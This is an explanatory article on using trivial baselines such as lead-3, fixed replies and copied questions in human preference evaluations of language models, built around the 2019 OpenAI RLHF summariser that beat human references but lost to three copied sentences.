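# Trivial heuristic baselines in human preference evaluations of language models

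## What a preference test measures and what a trivial baseline adds

In a human preference evaluation, people compare two or more outputs for the same input and choose the better one. Developers of language models rely on these evaluations for tasks with no single correct answer, such as summaries, advice and open-ended conversation, where automatic scores agree poorly with readers' opinions. The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that shows visitors two anonymous replies to their question and collects their votes. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the platform and a set of 100,000 votes.

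A trivial baseline is an output that a fixed rule produces without any training for the task. The standard example, from news summarisation, is lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article as the summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers that raters preferred to human-written summaries but not to lead-3.

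### From one choice to a win rate

Two systems summarize a newspaper article about a town that is closing its only bridge. System A writes, "The bridge will close for six weeks from Monday, and drivers will have to go round by the motorway." System B writes, "The council has announced a closure that will affect residents." A rater reads the article, sees the two summaries in random order with no names attached, and picks A's.

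One choice is weak evidence, so the researchers repeat the comparison with 230 articles. The rater declares a tie on 30 of them, prefers A on 116 and prefers B on 84. Excluding ties, A's win rate is 58%.

The way ties are handled can change the headline figure. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards them and defines the quantity of interest as the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers one model to the other under the given protocol, with 50% meaning indifference. Counting every tie as a success for A would instead yield 63% from the same data. The protocol also matters because different raters or instructions can produce a different win rate from the same texts.

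The 58% is also an estimate from a sample of articles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a score that is either yes or no, where p is the measured rate and n the number of independent judgments:

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

For A, the standard error is sqrt(0.58 × 0.42/200), or about 0.035. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 51% to 65%. A is probably the better-liked system, but the data are compatible with a very small lead.

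The formula assumes that the judgments are independent. If three raters judge each of the 200 articles, the test has 600 votes, but votes on the same article tend to be correlated. Using n = 600 therefore makes the error look smaller than it is. Miller found the same problem with related questions in ordinary benchmarks. On one reading-comprehension test, the standard error that allowed for grouping was about three times the one that assumed independence. A simple remedy is to take the majority vote on each article and keep n at 200.

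According to Lee's rule of thumb, a test needs about 2.63/d² decisive judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, where d is the true win rate's margin over 50%. For a true win rate of 58%, that is 2.63/0.08², or about 411 judgments, twice as many as in the bridge example. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that two models are equal. If a team finds no clear difference between its system and lead-3, the two may still differ in quality, but the team has not shown that its training produced an improvement the raters noticed.

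### References, supervised models and RLHF

Preference tests often compare a system's output with a reference, a human-written output that the dataset supplies as an example of a good answer. References come from very different sources. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit data in which the reference for each post is a short summary by the person who wrote it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses professional tasks, and each reference is a piece of work by an expert in the occupation. The tasks take these experts seven hours on average.

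Supervised training teaches a model to imitate the references by raising the probability of whatever the human writers wrote. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad references as well as good ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' choices as the training signal. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using supervised learning. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a reward model, which takes an input and an output and returns a single number that should be higher for outputs raters would choose. Finally, the language model generates many outputs,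 the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert describes the stage it belongs to as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

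Raters' habits can affect a preference test twice when the model was also trained on human preferences. If raters tend to prefer longer summaries, the reward model learns to give long summaries high scores, the language model learns to write them, and similar raters then vote for them in the final evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had supplied its training data. A win under those conditions shows that the training fitted the raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what the researchers care about.

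### Scores from many comparisons

With two systems, a win rate is enough. With twenty, some pairs never meet, and a system can build up a high average by facing weak opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this as a reason why Chatbot Arena ranks models by a score from the Bradley–Terry model and not by average win rate. The Bradley–Terry model assigns one score to each system and predicts win rates from the differences. If A has score a and B has score b, then

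P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If B has a score of 0 and A has a score of 0.32, the formula predicts that A beats B in 1/(1 + exp(−0.32)) of comparisons, or 58%, as in the bridge example. If a third system, C, has a score of −0.53, A should beat it 70% of the time and B should beat it 63% of the time, even if no rater compared B with C.

That prediction depends on the assumption that one score per system is enough to describe raters' preferences. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

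Reward models typically use the same formula, but they score single outputs instead of systems. Training adjusts the scores so that the outputs raters chose rank above the ones they rejected.

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a table of scores can show which system is ahead without showing whether any system is good. If researchers enter a trivial baseline like any other competitor, they can set its score to zero. Each remaining score then shows how far a system is above or below a rule that needed no learning.

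### What a trivial baseline is for

A trivial baseline is most familiar as a floor. If a system has learned to summarise, raters should prefer its summaries to three copied sentences, and by more than the standard error can explain. An example from outside preference testing shows what can happen without this check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o. Some requests were deliberately impossible, and for those the scoring rule accepted any agent that left the booking records unchanged. The problem could not be detected from the GPT-4o agent's score alone. The paper's checklist for benchmark builders includes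 reporting how trivial agents perform.

A baseline can also test a rival explanation for a win. Suppose a system beats the references in 70% of comparisons, and a sceptic suspects that raters simply like long summaries. The researchers can build a rule that supplies length and as little else as possible, such as sampling several drafts from an untuned model and submitting the longest, and run it against the same references. If the rule also wins about 70% of the time, length (or something that comes with it) is enough to produce a win of that size, and the developers need other evidence for their system. If it wins 45%, length alone looks like a poor explanation. Even if the rule matches the system's win rate, this doesn't prove that the system won because of its length, since raters may have preferred the two for different reasons.

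We can learn more from such a test when the rule cleanly isolates the suspected feature. Lead-3 does not do this very well. Its sentences are copied, so they are usually accurate and fluent, and they may also be longer than the reference. Any of these properties could explain why lead-3 wins.

The third use is as a manipulation check, a condition with a known right outcome that tests whether the raters can detect a difference at all. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) describes a version for translation in which about a fifth of each batch is control items. Some are exact repeats, which a consistent worker should score about the same both times. Others are deliberately degraded translations, which the worker should score significantly lower. A summarisation test could include the first three sentences of a different article as a summary, which should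 lose. If it wins a third of its comparisons, something is wrong with the raters, the instructions or the interface, and the other win rates from the same batch are suspect.

Lead-3 from the correct article cannot be used to screen raters, because nobody knows beforehand that it should lose. A designer who assumes it should, and removes the raters who choose it, will discard the preferences the baseline was included to measure.

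### Why a win over the human reference is not enough

A comparison with human writing doesn't replace a comparison with a trivial baseline. Raters can prefer a system's summaries to the human-written references and still prefer lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, to both.

A system might win 70% of its comparisons with the references for any of three reasons, or a mixture of them. The references may be poor. Someone who adds a line to the end of a Reddit post is not trying to write the best possible summary, and beating that line may be easy. Or the references may be fine, but the raters reward a surface feature, such as length or copied wording, that they can check faster than the content. Or the system's summaries may really be better. Collecting ten thousand more judgments would shrink the standard error but would not show which of these explanations is right.

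Machine translation researchers met this problem some years ago. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2018 competition in which the best English-to-Czech system significantly outperformed the human reference translation. Those who reported this result warned against taking it as proof that machines had caught up with human translators. According to the paper, such a claim depends on how the references were made, who the raters are, and whether they see the surrounding text.

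Better references help with only part of this. *GDPval* has a very strong reference, and its graders were experts in the relevant occupation who spent over an hour on each comparison without being told which work came from a model. They often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in 2025, won or tied against the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons and stood out for its formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Layout is part of professional work, so a win on those grounds may be deserved, but readers cannot tell from the 47.6% alone how much of it came from layout.

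A baseline adds a second measurement against the same references. If lead-3 also beats them, say in 75% of comparisons, then the system's 70% is no evidence of learning, because a rule with no learning does at least as well. If lead-3 wins only 30%, then being an accurate, fluent extract is not enough to beat the references, and the system's 70% is stronger evidence, though features that lead-3 lacks may still explain part of it. In the first case, the win rates don't show why lead-3 won. The references may have been bad, the raters may have been checking for copied sentences, or the opening of a news story may be a decent summary of it. Someone has to read the texts to decide among these explanations.

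## The summarisers that beat human writers and lost to three copied sentences

The best-documented case of a trivial baseline winning a preference test is an experiment that Ziegler and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. Their model was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far weaker than anything a developer would choose for summarisation today, so the win rates don't apply to current systems. The case is still worth studying in detail because the team published nearly every relevant comparison, including those their own system lost.

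### The experiment

The team used two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with short highlights from the news sites, which serve as reference summaries. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with short summaries by their writers. The team cut each text to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and limited the model's summaries to 75.

Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best. The team used these choices to train GPT-2 by RLHF. During training, raters kept comparing the model's newest summaries, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the choices collected so far. The main model for each dataset was trained with 60,000 labels and no reference summaries.

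The comparison included three other versions of GPT-2: the untuned model, a supervised model trained on the reference summaries, and a combined model trained first with supervision and then with RLHF. The supervised model learned from the whole training set, which had far more than 60,000 examples. Lead-3 was the only competitor that didn't use a model. The team cut it to about the same length as the generated summaries, so it occasionally had two sentences instead of three.

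For each pair of systems, the team drew 1,024 articles or posts, produced one summary from each system and asked three raters to choose. The system with at least two of the three votes won that article.

### The win rates

The table shows the share of articles that the first-named system won.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model over untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| RLHF model over supervised model | 97% | 80% |
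| RLHF model over combined model | 80% | 74% |
| RLHF model over references | 96% | 84% |
| RLHF model over lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Lead-3 over references | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 over supervised model | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 over combined model | 75% | 85% |

With 1,024 articles, each of the two losses to lead-3 has a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way, so chance in the choice of articles doesn't explain the losses.

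Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. On TL;DR, a model trained with 30,000 labels beat the 60,000-label model on 60% of posts, which is odd if more labels help, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise. Lead-3 beat the 60,000-label model on only 55%. Two versions of the same method thus differed more than the method and the baseline did, so another training run might have come out slightly ahead of lead-3 on Reddit posts. The news result looks more secure, because the largest upset among the RLHF models there was a 53% win for the 15,000-label version, compared with 60% for lead-3.

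Even if the model had narrowly beaten lead-3 by chance, that would have been a disappointing result from 60,000 labels, given how easily it beat everything else.

### What the model had learned

The RLHF model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail, while the combined model took 6% and 30%. People rarely do this. In the figures that accompany *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post by the same OpenAI team, 1% of the sentences in the Reddit references and 3% of those in the news references appear in the source.

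One of the published Reddit samples shows this. The post is a long, affectionate account of a musician's work, and it opens with a remark that the writer had first meant to leave it as a YouTube comment. The writer's own summary, which serves as the reference, reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The RLHF model skipped the opening remark and copied four sentences from the next paragraph, about being a musician and loving her music. A rater could reasonably pick the copied sentences.

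The RLHF model usually skipped preambles. It began its summary with the first three words of the source on 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but those figures fell to 0.2% and 1.4% when the source opened with a preamble. A Reddit post counted as having a preamble if it began with a word such as "hi" or "so", and a news article if it had a colon within its first three words. The paper calls its models "smart copiers" because of this behaviour, which differs from that of lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences even if they include a greeting.

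But there are two reasons not to make much of it. Untuned GPT-2 also avoided preambles, so this behaviour did not establish that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying. By the paper's counts, such preambles also open only about one Reddit post in eight and one news article in 45, so on most inputs skipping them gave the model no advantage over lead-3.

Copying did make the summaries accurate. The authors read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

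| System | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined model | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The supervised and combined models paraphrased, and at this size they did it badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false statements. The sample was only thirty texts and the judges had built the systems, but a gap of 26 to 8 is too wide for either limitation to matter much.

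### Why raters chose copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. On this account, untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied text, raters correctly rewarded the copied summaries for their accuracy, and training reinforced the copying.

The printed instructions fit this explanation, since nothing in them discourages copying. They describe a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and able to stand on its own, and a bad one as including information that isn't in the text. For news articles, raters also had to mark down quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. The authors recall telling raters to penalise redundancy too, but the printed instructions don't mention it. Raters also learned from about 100 worked examples, which may have covered it.

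Accuracy easily explains why the RLHF model beat the supervised model. It explains the wins over the reference summaries less well, since people summarising their own posts should seldom get them wrong. OpenAI's researchers therefore add that raters were probably checking for copied text because that is quick. Their blog post gives the suspected rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". A rater paid to get through many comparisons can follow that rule without reading the article properly. The team noticed the problem too late, because raters had to return labels within about half an hour so that training could continue. By the time the quality checks caught a careless worker, some of that worker's choices might already have gone into the reward model.

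The authors inferred the shortcut from their own disagreement with the raters, having read the references and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They did not measure it directly, for instance by timing raters or by planting copied but irrelevant sentences.

The agreement figures are some evidence that the summary raters shared a habit the authors lacked. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters picked the same one 46% of the time, but a rater and an author only 38%. Two authors agreed 61% of the time, and random choice would give 25%. (The main text of the paper gives 46% for authors and raters, but the appendix gives that figure for pairs of raters.) On a different task, picking the most cheerful continuation of a story, raters agreed with each other less often (38%) than with the authors (44%). The margins of error are up to five points,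 though, and all the summaries in this check came from untuned GPT-2. Nobody measured how far authors and raters agreed about references or lead-3.

Neither explanation accounts well for the RLHF model's loss to lead-3 on news. The model copied 98% of its sentences from the articles, and 29 of its 30 summaries were accurate, so lead-3 could beat it only slightly on copying or accuracy. Raters still preferred lead-3 on 60% of the articles. They must have liked something else about the first three sentences, but the paper doesn't identify what.

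### A Bradley–Terry check

Suppose the team had compared both the RLHF model and lead-3 with the references but never with each other. The Bradley–Terry model would let a reader predict the missing result. Set the references' score to zero. A system that beats them with probability P then has a score of ln(P/(1 − P)). On TL;DR:

RLHF model: ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18

lead-3: ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48

P(RLHF model beats lead-3) = 1/(1 + exp(0.30)) ≈ 43%

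The same calculation for CNN/Daily Mail gives scores of 1.66 and 2.09 and predicts 39%. The observed figures were 45% and 40%, so the model appears to fit well.

The RLHF model and lead-3 can also be compared through the supervised model and the combined model, which both faced. On TL;DR, the RLHF model beat the combined model 80% of the time, a score difference of 1.39, and lead-3 beat the combined model 75% of the time, a difference of 1.10. On these scores, the RLHF model should beat lead-3.

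| Predicted share for the RLHF model against lead-3 | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Through the references | 43% | 39% |
| Through the supervised model | 50% | 33% |
| Through the combined model | 57% | 33% |
| Observed | 45% | 40% |

The good fit through the references is partly luck. Near 100%, a small change in the win rate changes the score a lot. Going from 96% to 97%, for example, raises the odds from 24 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The published figures are whole percentages, so "96%" could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%. From rounding alone, the TL;DR prediction could be anywhere between 35% and 50%. Sampling error gives a 95% range of about 32% to 54%, so the prediction would have looked right whether lead-3 had won comfortably or narrowly lost.

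Rounding cannot explain the error in the prediction made through the combined model, because it matters little for percentages as far from 100% as 80% and 75%. The 95% range for that prediction is about 52% to 62%, while the range for the observed 45% is 42% to 48%. On news, the prediction of 33% is also off, but by less, and chance could account for much of the difference.

The majority vote does not explain the misfit either, although it exaggerates every lead. If each of three raters independently prefers a system with probability p, at least two of them do so with probability 3p² − 2p³. On this assumption, a 97% share of articles corresponds to about 90% of individual votes, and the RLHF model's 45% and 40% against lead-3 correspond to about 47% and 43%. Lead-3's advantage among individual raters was therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But converting the shares to individual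 votes, applying the prediction formula and converting back changes the predictions by only about one percentage point.

That leaves two possible explanations. One score per system may not be enough to describe what raters liked, because they may have judged different pairs on different qualities. Or the raters themselves may have differed between comparisons, which is plausible given how much trouble the team had with quality control. The published win rates can't be used to tell which explanation is right, but both are reasons to test a system against the baseline directly. On Reddit posts, a reader who inferred the winner from how each did against the combined model would have picked the wrong one.

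### Expert ratings of lead-3

If lead-3 ranked high only because raters were hurried, careful raters should rank it lower. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) comes close to testing this for news. Three experts, all of whom had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, including lead-3's, as well as the references. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences hang together), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content). After a first round, they went back over scores that differed by more than two points.

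| Expert average | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Pegasus | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.26 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| Pointer Generator | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |

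BART, Pegasus and T5 were the strongest models of the time, pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained to summarise. NEUSUM selects whole sentences from anywhere in the article, and Pointer Generator writes its own sentences but can copy words from the source. Fabbri and colleagues name Pegasus, BART and T5 as the best on most qualities, but Lead-3 is level with them. In a plain average of the four columns, only BART scores higher than Lead-3, by about 0.01. The three models score slightly but consistently higher than Lead-3 on relevance, the quality that most depends on understanding the article.

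The experts rated lead-3 above the references on all four qualities, so laziness alone doesn't explain why the raters preferred it on news. (Lead-3 also beat the CNN/Daily Mail references in later work by Stiennon and colleagues.) The references often contained hyperlinks and teasers for other stories, which the experts counted as unsupported statements. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI team's view that the references were accurate. The relevance scores also go against the team's view that the references better conveyed the overall message, at least for news. There is no equivalent check on the Reddit references, so the shortcut could still help explain the raters' preference there, along with the poor quality of summaries like the one about Emma.

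The coherence column also suggests a possible reason lead-3 beat the RLHF model on news. NEUSUM copies whole sentences and matches lead-3 on consistency, but scores almost a full point lower on coherence. Sentences from different parts of an article may not follow from one another, whereas the first three were written to be read together. The RLHF model also chose its sentences, so it may have lost coherence in the same way. This is a guess, because the experts rated the untuned GPT-2 and nobody has published comparable ratings of the RLHF model.

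The study also had five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rate every summary. Its table of system scores averages only the experts' ratings, so there is no published crowd rating of lead-3 to compare with theirs. The paper does report that the correlation between the crowd's and the experts' average scores was close to zero. The experts gave one summary with factual errors 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 3.4. Another summary got full marks from the experts on everything but between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the two sets of ratings against each other, found no visible relation and used only the experts'.

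Yet the crowd workers were not answering at random. Their agreement with each other was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the experts' 0.43 in their first round. After that round, a designer who checked only agreement between raters would have had no reason to prefer the experts. The experts' agreement rose to 0.72 after their second round.

Human-written references do better in more recent work. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters compared one human summary with the outputs of five language models. They scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, and this lead grew when the human summaries were freshly written. On coherence, they scored the human summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT and Claude. If the raters had made a single overall choice, as Scale's raters did in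 2019, the result would have combined these opposite differences into one number.

### The same results without lead-3

Without the lead-3 rows, four of the 2019 win rates remain, all of them wins for the RLHF model, including 96% and 84% over the human-written references. A reader who saw only those four would have concluded that 60,000 comparisons had made a small language model a better summariser than the people who wrote the references, and much better than a model trained on their work.

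Even without the lead-3 baseline, a careful reader might have been suspicious, because the paper called the wins over the references worrisome and reported how much the model copied. But the copying could have been read as skilful selection. Choosing the right sentences is a respectable way to summarise, many published systems do nothing else, and the model's habit of skipping preambles would have looked like evidence of good judgment. That reading is much harder to sustain when raters preferred lead-3, which always copies the first three sentences.

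Training still improved the model, despite its loss to lead-3. The RLHF model beat untuned GPT-2 on more than nine texts in ten, and its summaries contained far fewer falsehoods. But the result against lead-3 meant that its wins over the reference summaries did not demonstrate skill at summarising. The direct comparison with lead-3 took 3,072 votes per dataset, about a twentieth of the number of labels used to train the model.

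## Choosing the baselines for a given test

Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, suited the 2019 summarisation test because copying was most of what the RLHF model had learned. It would be useless in a test of medical advice, where there is no article to copy. The designer of each new test has to work out which trivial outputs could plausibly win, preferably before any votes come in, because afterwards it is tempting to report only the baselines that the system beat.

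### A procedure

Suppose a team has trained a model to answer questions about household repairs and hopes raters will prefer its answers to those written by plumbers and electricians.

The team should start by listing every reason raters might choose the model's answers even if the advice were no better. The answers may be longer, or set out in neat numbered steps. They may be general enough to sound sensible for any repair. They may be close to the top search result, in which case the training added little. Or the raters may know too little about plumbing to tell whether an answer deals with the right kind of tap.

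For each explanation, the team then chooses the simplest output that has the suspected property and as little else as possible. To test whether raters reward advice that merely sounds sensible, it could send the same reply to every question: "Turn off the supply first, don't force anything, and call a professional if you are unsure." This reply contains no knowledge of any particular repair, so if it beats the tradespeople's answers in 30% of comparisons, raters are giving a lot of credit for a cautious tone.

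The last step is to build the strongest baseline that the rule allows, because a weak one makes the system look better than it is. The team might write ten fixed replies, try them on questions outside the test and keep the one that does best. Before running the test, it should also write down which result would change its conclusion. For example, it might commit to not describing a win as evidence of repair knowledge if the fixed reply does nearly as well.

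| Suspicion | Simplest baseline | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: raters choose text they recognise from the source | The opening of the source, cut to the system's usual length | The same rule, skipping greetings and quotations, or the passage where that kind of document states its conclusions |
| Length: raters choose longer answers | The longest of eight drafts from an untuned model | A weaker model's answer, padded with restatements to the system's length |
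| Formatting: raters choose neat layouts | A weaker model's answer, with headings and bullet points from a script | The same words in a professional layout |
| Generic wording: raters reward phrases that fit any question | One fixed reply to every question | The best of ten fixed replies, or a rule that turns the user's own words into a reply, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did |
| Retrieval: a search would do as well | The top search result, or a stored answer to the most similar question | The longest of the top few results |
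| Different question: raters don't check whether the answer fits | The system's own answer to an unrelated question | Its answer to a similar question, such as one about another kind of tap |

The baseline for the different-question suspicion is a manipulation check and should lose. The other baselines in the table might deserve to win sometimes.

Making a baseline stronger often makes its results harder to interpret. The longest of several search results is a stronger baseline than the top one, but if it wins, the team won't know whether raters liked the content or the length. Whether strength or interpretability matters more depends on the claim. A team that wants to show its training was worth the trouble needs the strongest simple baseline it can find, whatever makes it strong. A team that claims raters chose the model for its accuracy and not its length needs a baseline that differs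 in length and little else.

### Why lead-3 is strong on news

News writers usually put the most important facts first. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński et al., 2019) asked people to mark the most important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of the choices fell in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second third and 15% in the last. A baseline that copies the opening therefore benefits from the journalist's judgment of what matters.

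The same paper compares lead-3 with 13 trained summarisers on ROUGE, a set of automatic scores that count the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. On single words, lead-3 scored 40.2 and the trained systems scored between 39.5 and 41.6. Five of the 13 scored below lead-3, one by only 0.01. The systems' summaries also overlapped much more with lead-3 (52 to 79 on the same scale) than with the references the systems had learned from.

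Kryściński and colleagues warn that rules based on this layout would not carry over to books or legal documents. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, had already tested several kinds of text. They compared the lead (here, the opening words up to a fixed length) with trained extractors, models that pick whole sentences from a document. They also retrained an extractor on documents with their sentences shuffled and tested it on normal documents. An extractor that depends on sentence position should do worse after this retraining.

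The table gives their results for one extractor. The score is the percentage of the reference's two-word phrases that appear in the summary.

| Source texts | Lead | Extractor | Extractor trained on shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC 2002 (news) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Personal stories on Reddit | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
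| Workplace meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical journal articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

On all three news datasets, the extractor beat the lead only slightly, and after training on shuffled sentences it fell below the lead. For meetings, the opening is a hopeless summary and shuffling did no harm. (There were only 20 test meetings and 48 test stories, so small differences in those rows mean little.)

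Kedzie and colleagues conclude that position dominates what these models learn from news but not from other texts. Medical articles are a partial exception. The lead scored only about half as much as the extractor, yet shuffling the sentences lowered the extractor's score by 2.8 points. Position apparently helps there too, but the useful sentences are not at the start. A designer who tried only the opening of a medical article would find a weak baseline and might wrongly give up on positional rules. The last few sentences of the conclusion would probably be a better baseline, although the study didn't test them.

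These scores are all automatic, so they are a weak reason to leave a baseline out of a test with people. Kryściński and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human ratings of individual summaries. Lead-3 did extremely well with raters on Reddit posts in 2019, even though the opening of a Reddit story scored as a mediocre summary in the results above. The two studies used different posts, references and length limits, but a designer who relied on the ROUGE scores might have left out the baseline that beat the RLHF model.

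### Copied questions and random answers

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, used the same kind of reasoning to test a metric. Their system looked up Wikipedia paragraphs and then wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It topped the public leaderboard, which scored answers by ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the system's answer and a human one, with gaps allowed. Each question had about 12 human answers, and the score used the closest match.

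"Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering" questioned whether a high ROUGE-L score meant a good answer. It calculated two lower bounds by scoring outputs that make no attempt at the task. The first output was the question repeated five times. It contained many of the names and terms a real answer would use, and repeating it made the output longer, which raises the score. The second was a random answer from the training data, which had the style of an answer but the wrong subject. For upper bounds, the paper scored the human answers against each other.

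| Output | Validation questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question pasted five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG (earlier trained system) | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR (earlier trained system) | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest answer to the seven most similar training questions | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| The authors' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |
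| Closest match between two human answers | 26.2 | not available |

On the validation questions, pasting the question five times scored higher on ROUGE-L than both earlier systems and came within 1.2 points of the longest human answer. The paper's own system scored 3.2 points above that human answer. Its higher score did not reflect better explanations, since volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties.

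The pasted question got a misleadingly high ROUGE-L score, but no rater saw it, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing it. These lower bounds are strong evidence against using ROUGE-L for long answers, but not evidence about human preferences. A designer of a preference test can borrow the method of identifying what the measurement might reward by mistake and building an output that offers only that, though human raters will usually require different outputs.

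The paper also includes a baseline that people did judge. Krishna and colleagues gave their system random Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the ones it had retrieved, and asked volunteers to compare the resulting answers with the normal ones. In one setting of the system, 78 votes went to the normal answers, 64 to the answers written with random paragraphs and 51 to neither. In another, the random version led by 63 votes to 52. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

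These volunteers' clear preference for human answers suggests that they could recognise a large difference in quality, although most were computer science students and said that many of the topics were unfamiliar. Looking up relevant documents, a resource-intensive part of the system, apparently made no difference they could notice.

The likely reason is that the system had seen most of the questions before. In a sample of 300 validation questions, 81% had a close paraphrase in the training data. This overlap also explains why returning a stored answer to a similar question, without generating any text, outscored both earlier systems. Any team that credits its results to a particular component can run the same kind of control by disabling that component and leaving everything else unchanged.

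### Trivial outputs that lose at once

Much of this may look dated because any current model should beat a copy of the question or a fixed reply in nearly every comparison. A developer could reasonably question paying raters to confirm that.

The developer is right about many baselines. A 98% win rate against a fixed reply shows that the raters were paying attention, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to establish that. Those comparisons are worth running because people sometimes misjudge which baselines will lose, as the success of empty responses on τ-bench showed. But a team that runs only such baselines will learn very little about why its system wins.

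A baseline is informative when the team can't confidently predict its result. For current models, this usually means taking a competent answer, which can come from a weaker model, and changing one thing about it. An answer written by a trained model isn't strictly a trivial baseline, but the change can still follow a fixed rule, such as adding headings and bullet points without changing the words.

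Say the weaker model's plain answers beat the new system on 25% of 400 questions, and the same answers with headings and bullet points beat it on 38%. The difference is 13 points, with a 95% margin of about six, so formatting evidently matters to these raters. The Bradley–Terry model gives a sense of how much:

Gap with plain answers: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

Gap with formatted answers: ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49

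Formatting alone closed more than half of the gap. If the new system's answers are full of headings and bullet points, much of its lead over the weaker model may come from them. The team can check this by stripping the formatting from the new system's answers and measuring how far its win rate falls.

The weaker model shouldn't be too weak. If its answers are plainly wrong, raters will reject them however they look, and the team will underestimate how much formatting sways raters when answers are similar in quality. Length is harder to isolate than formatting because extra sentences tend to add content, so someone has to check that the padding only repeats what the answer already contained.

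### Tests against paid professionals

The most ambitious current preference tests compare AI systems with people who do the work for a living. *GDPval* uses tasks from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and product designs. The professionals reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project.

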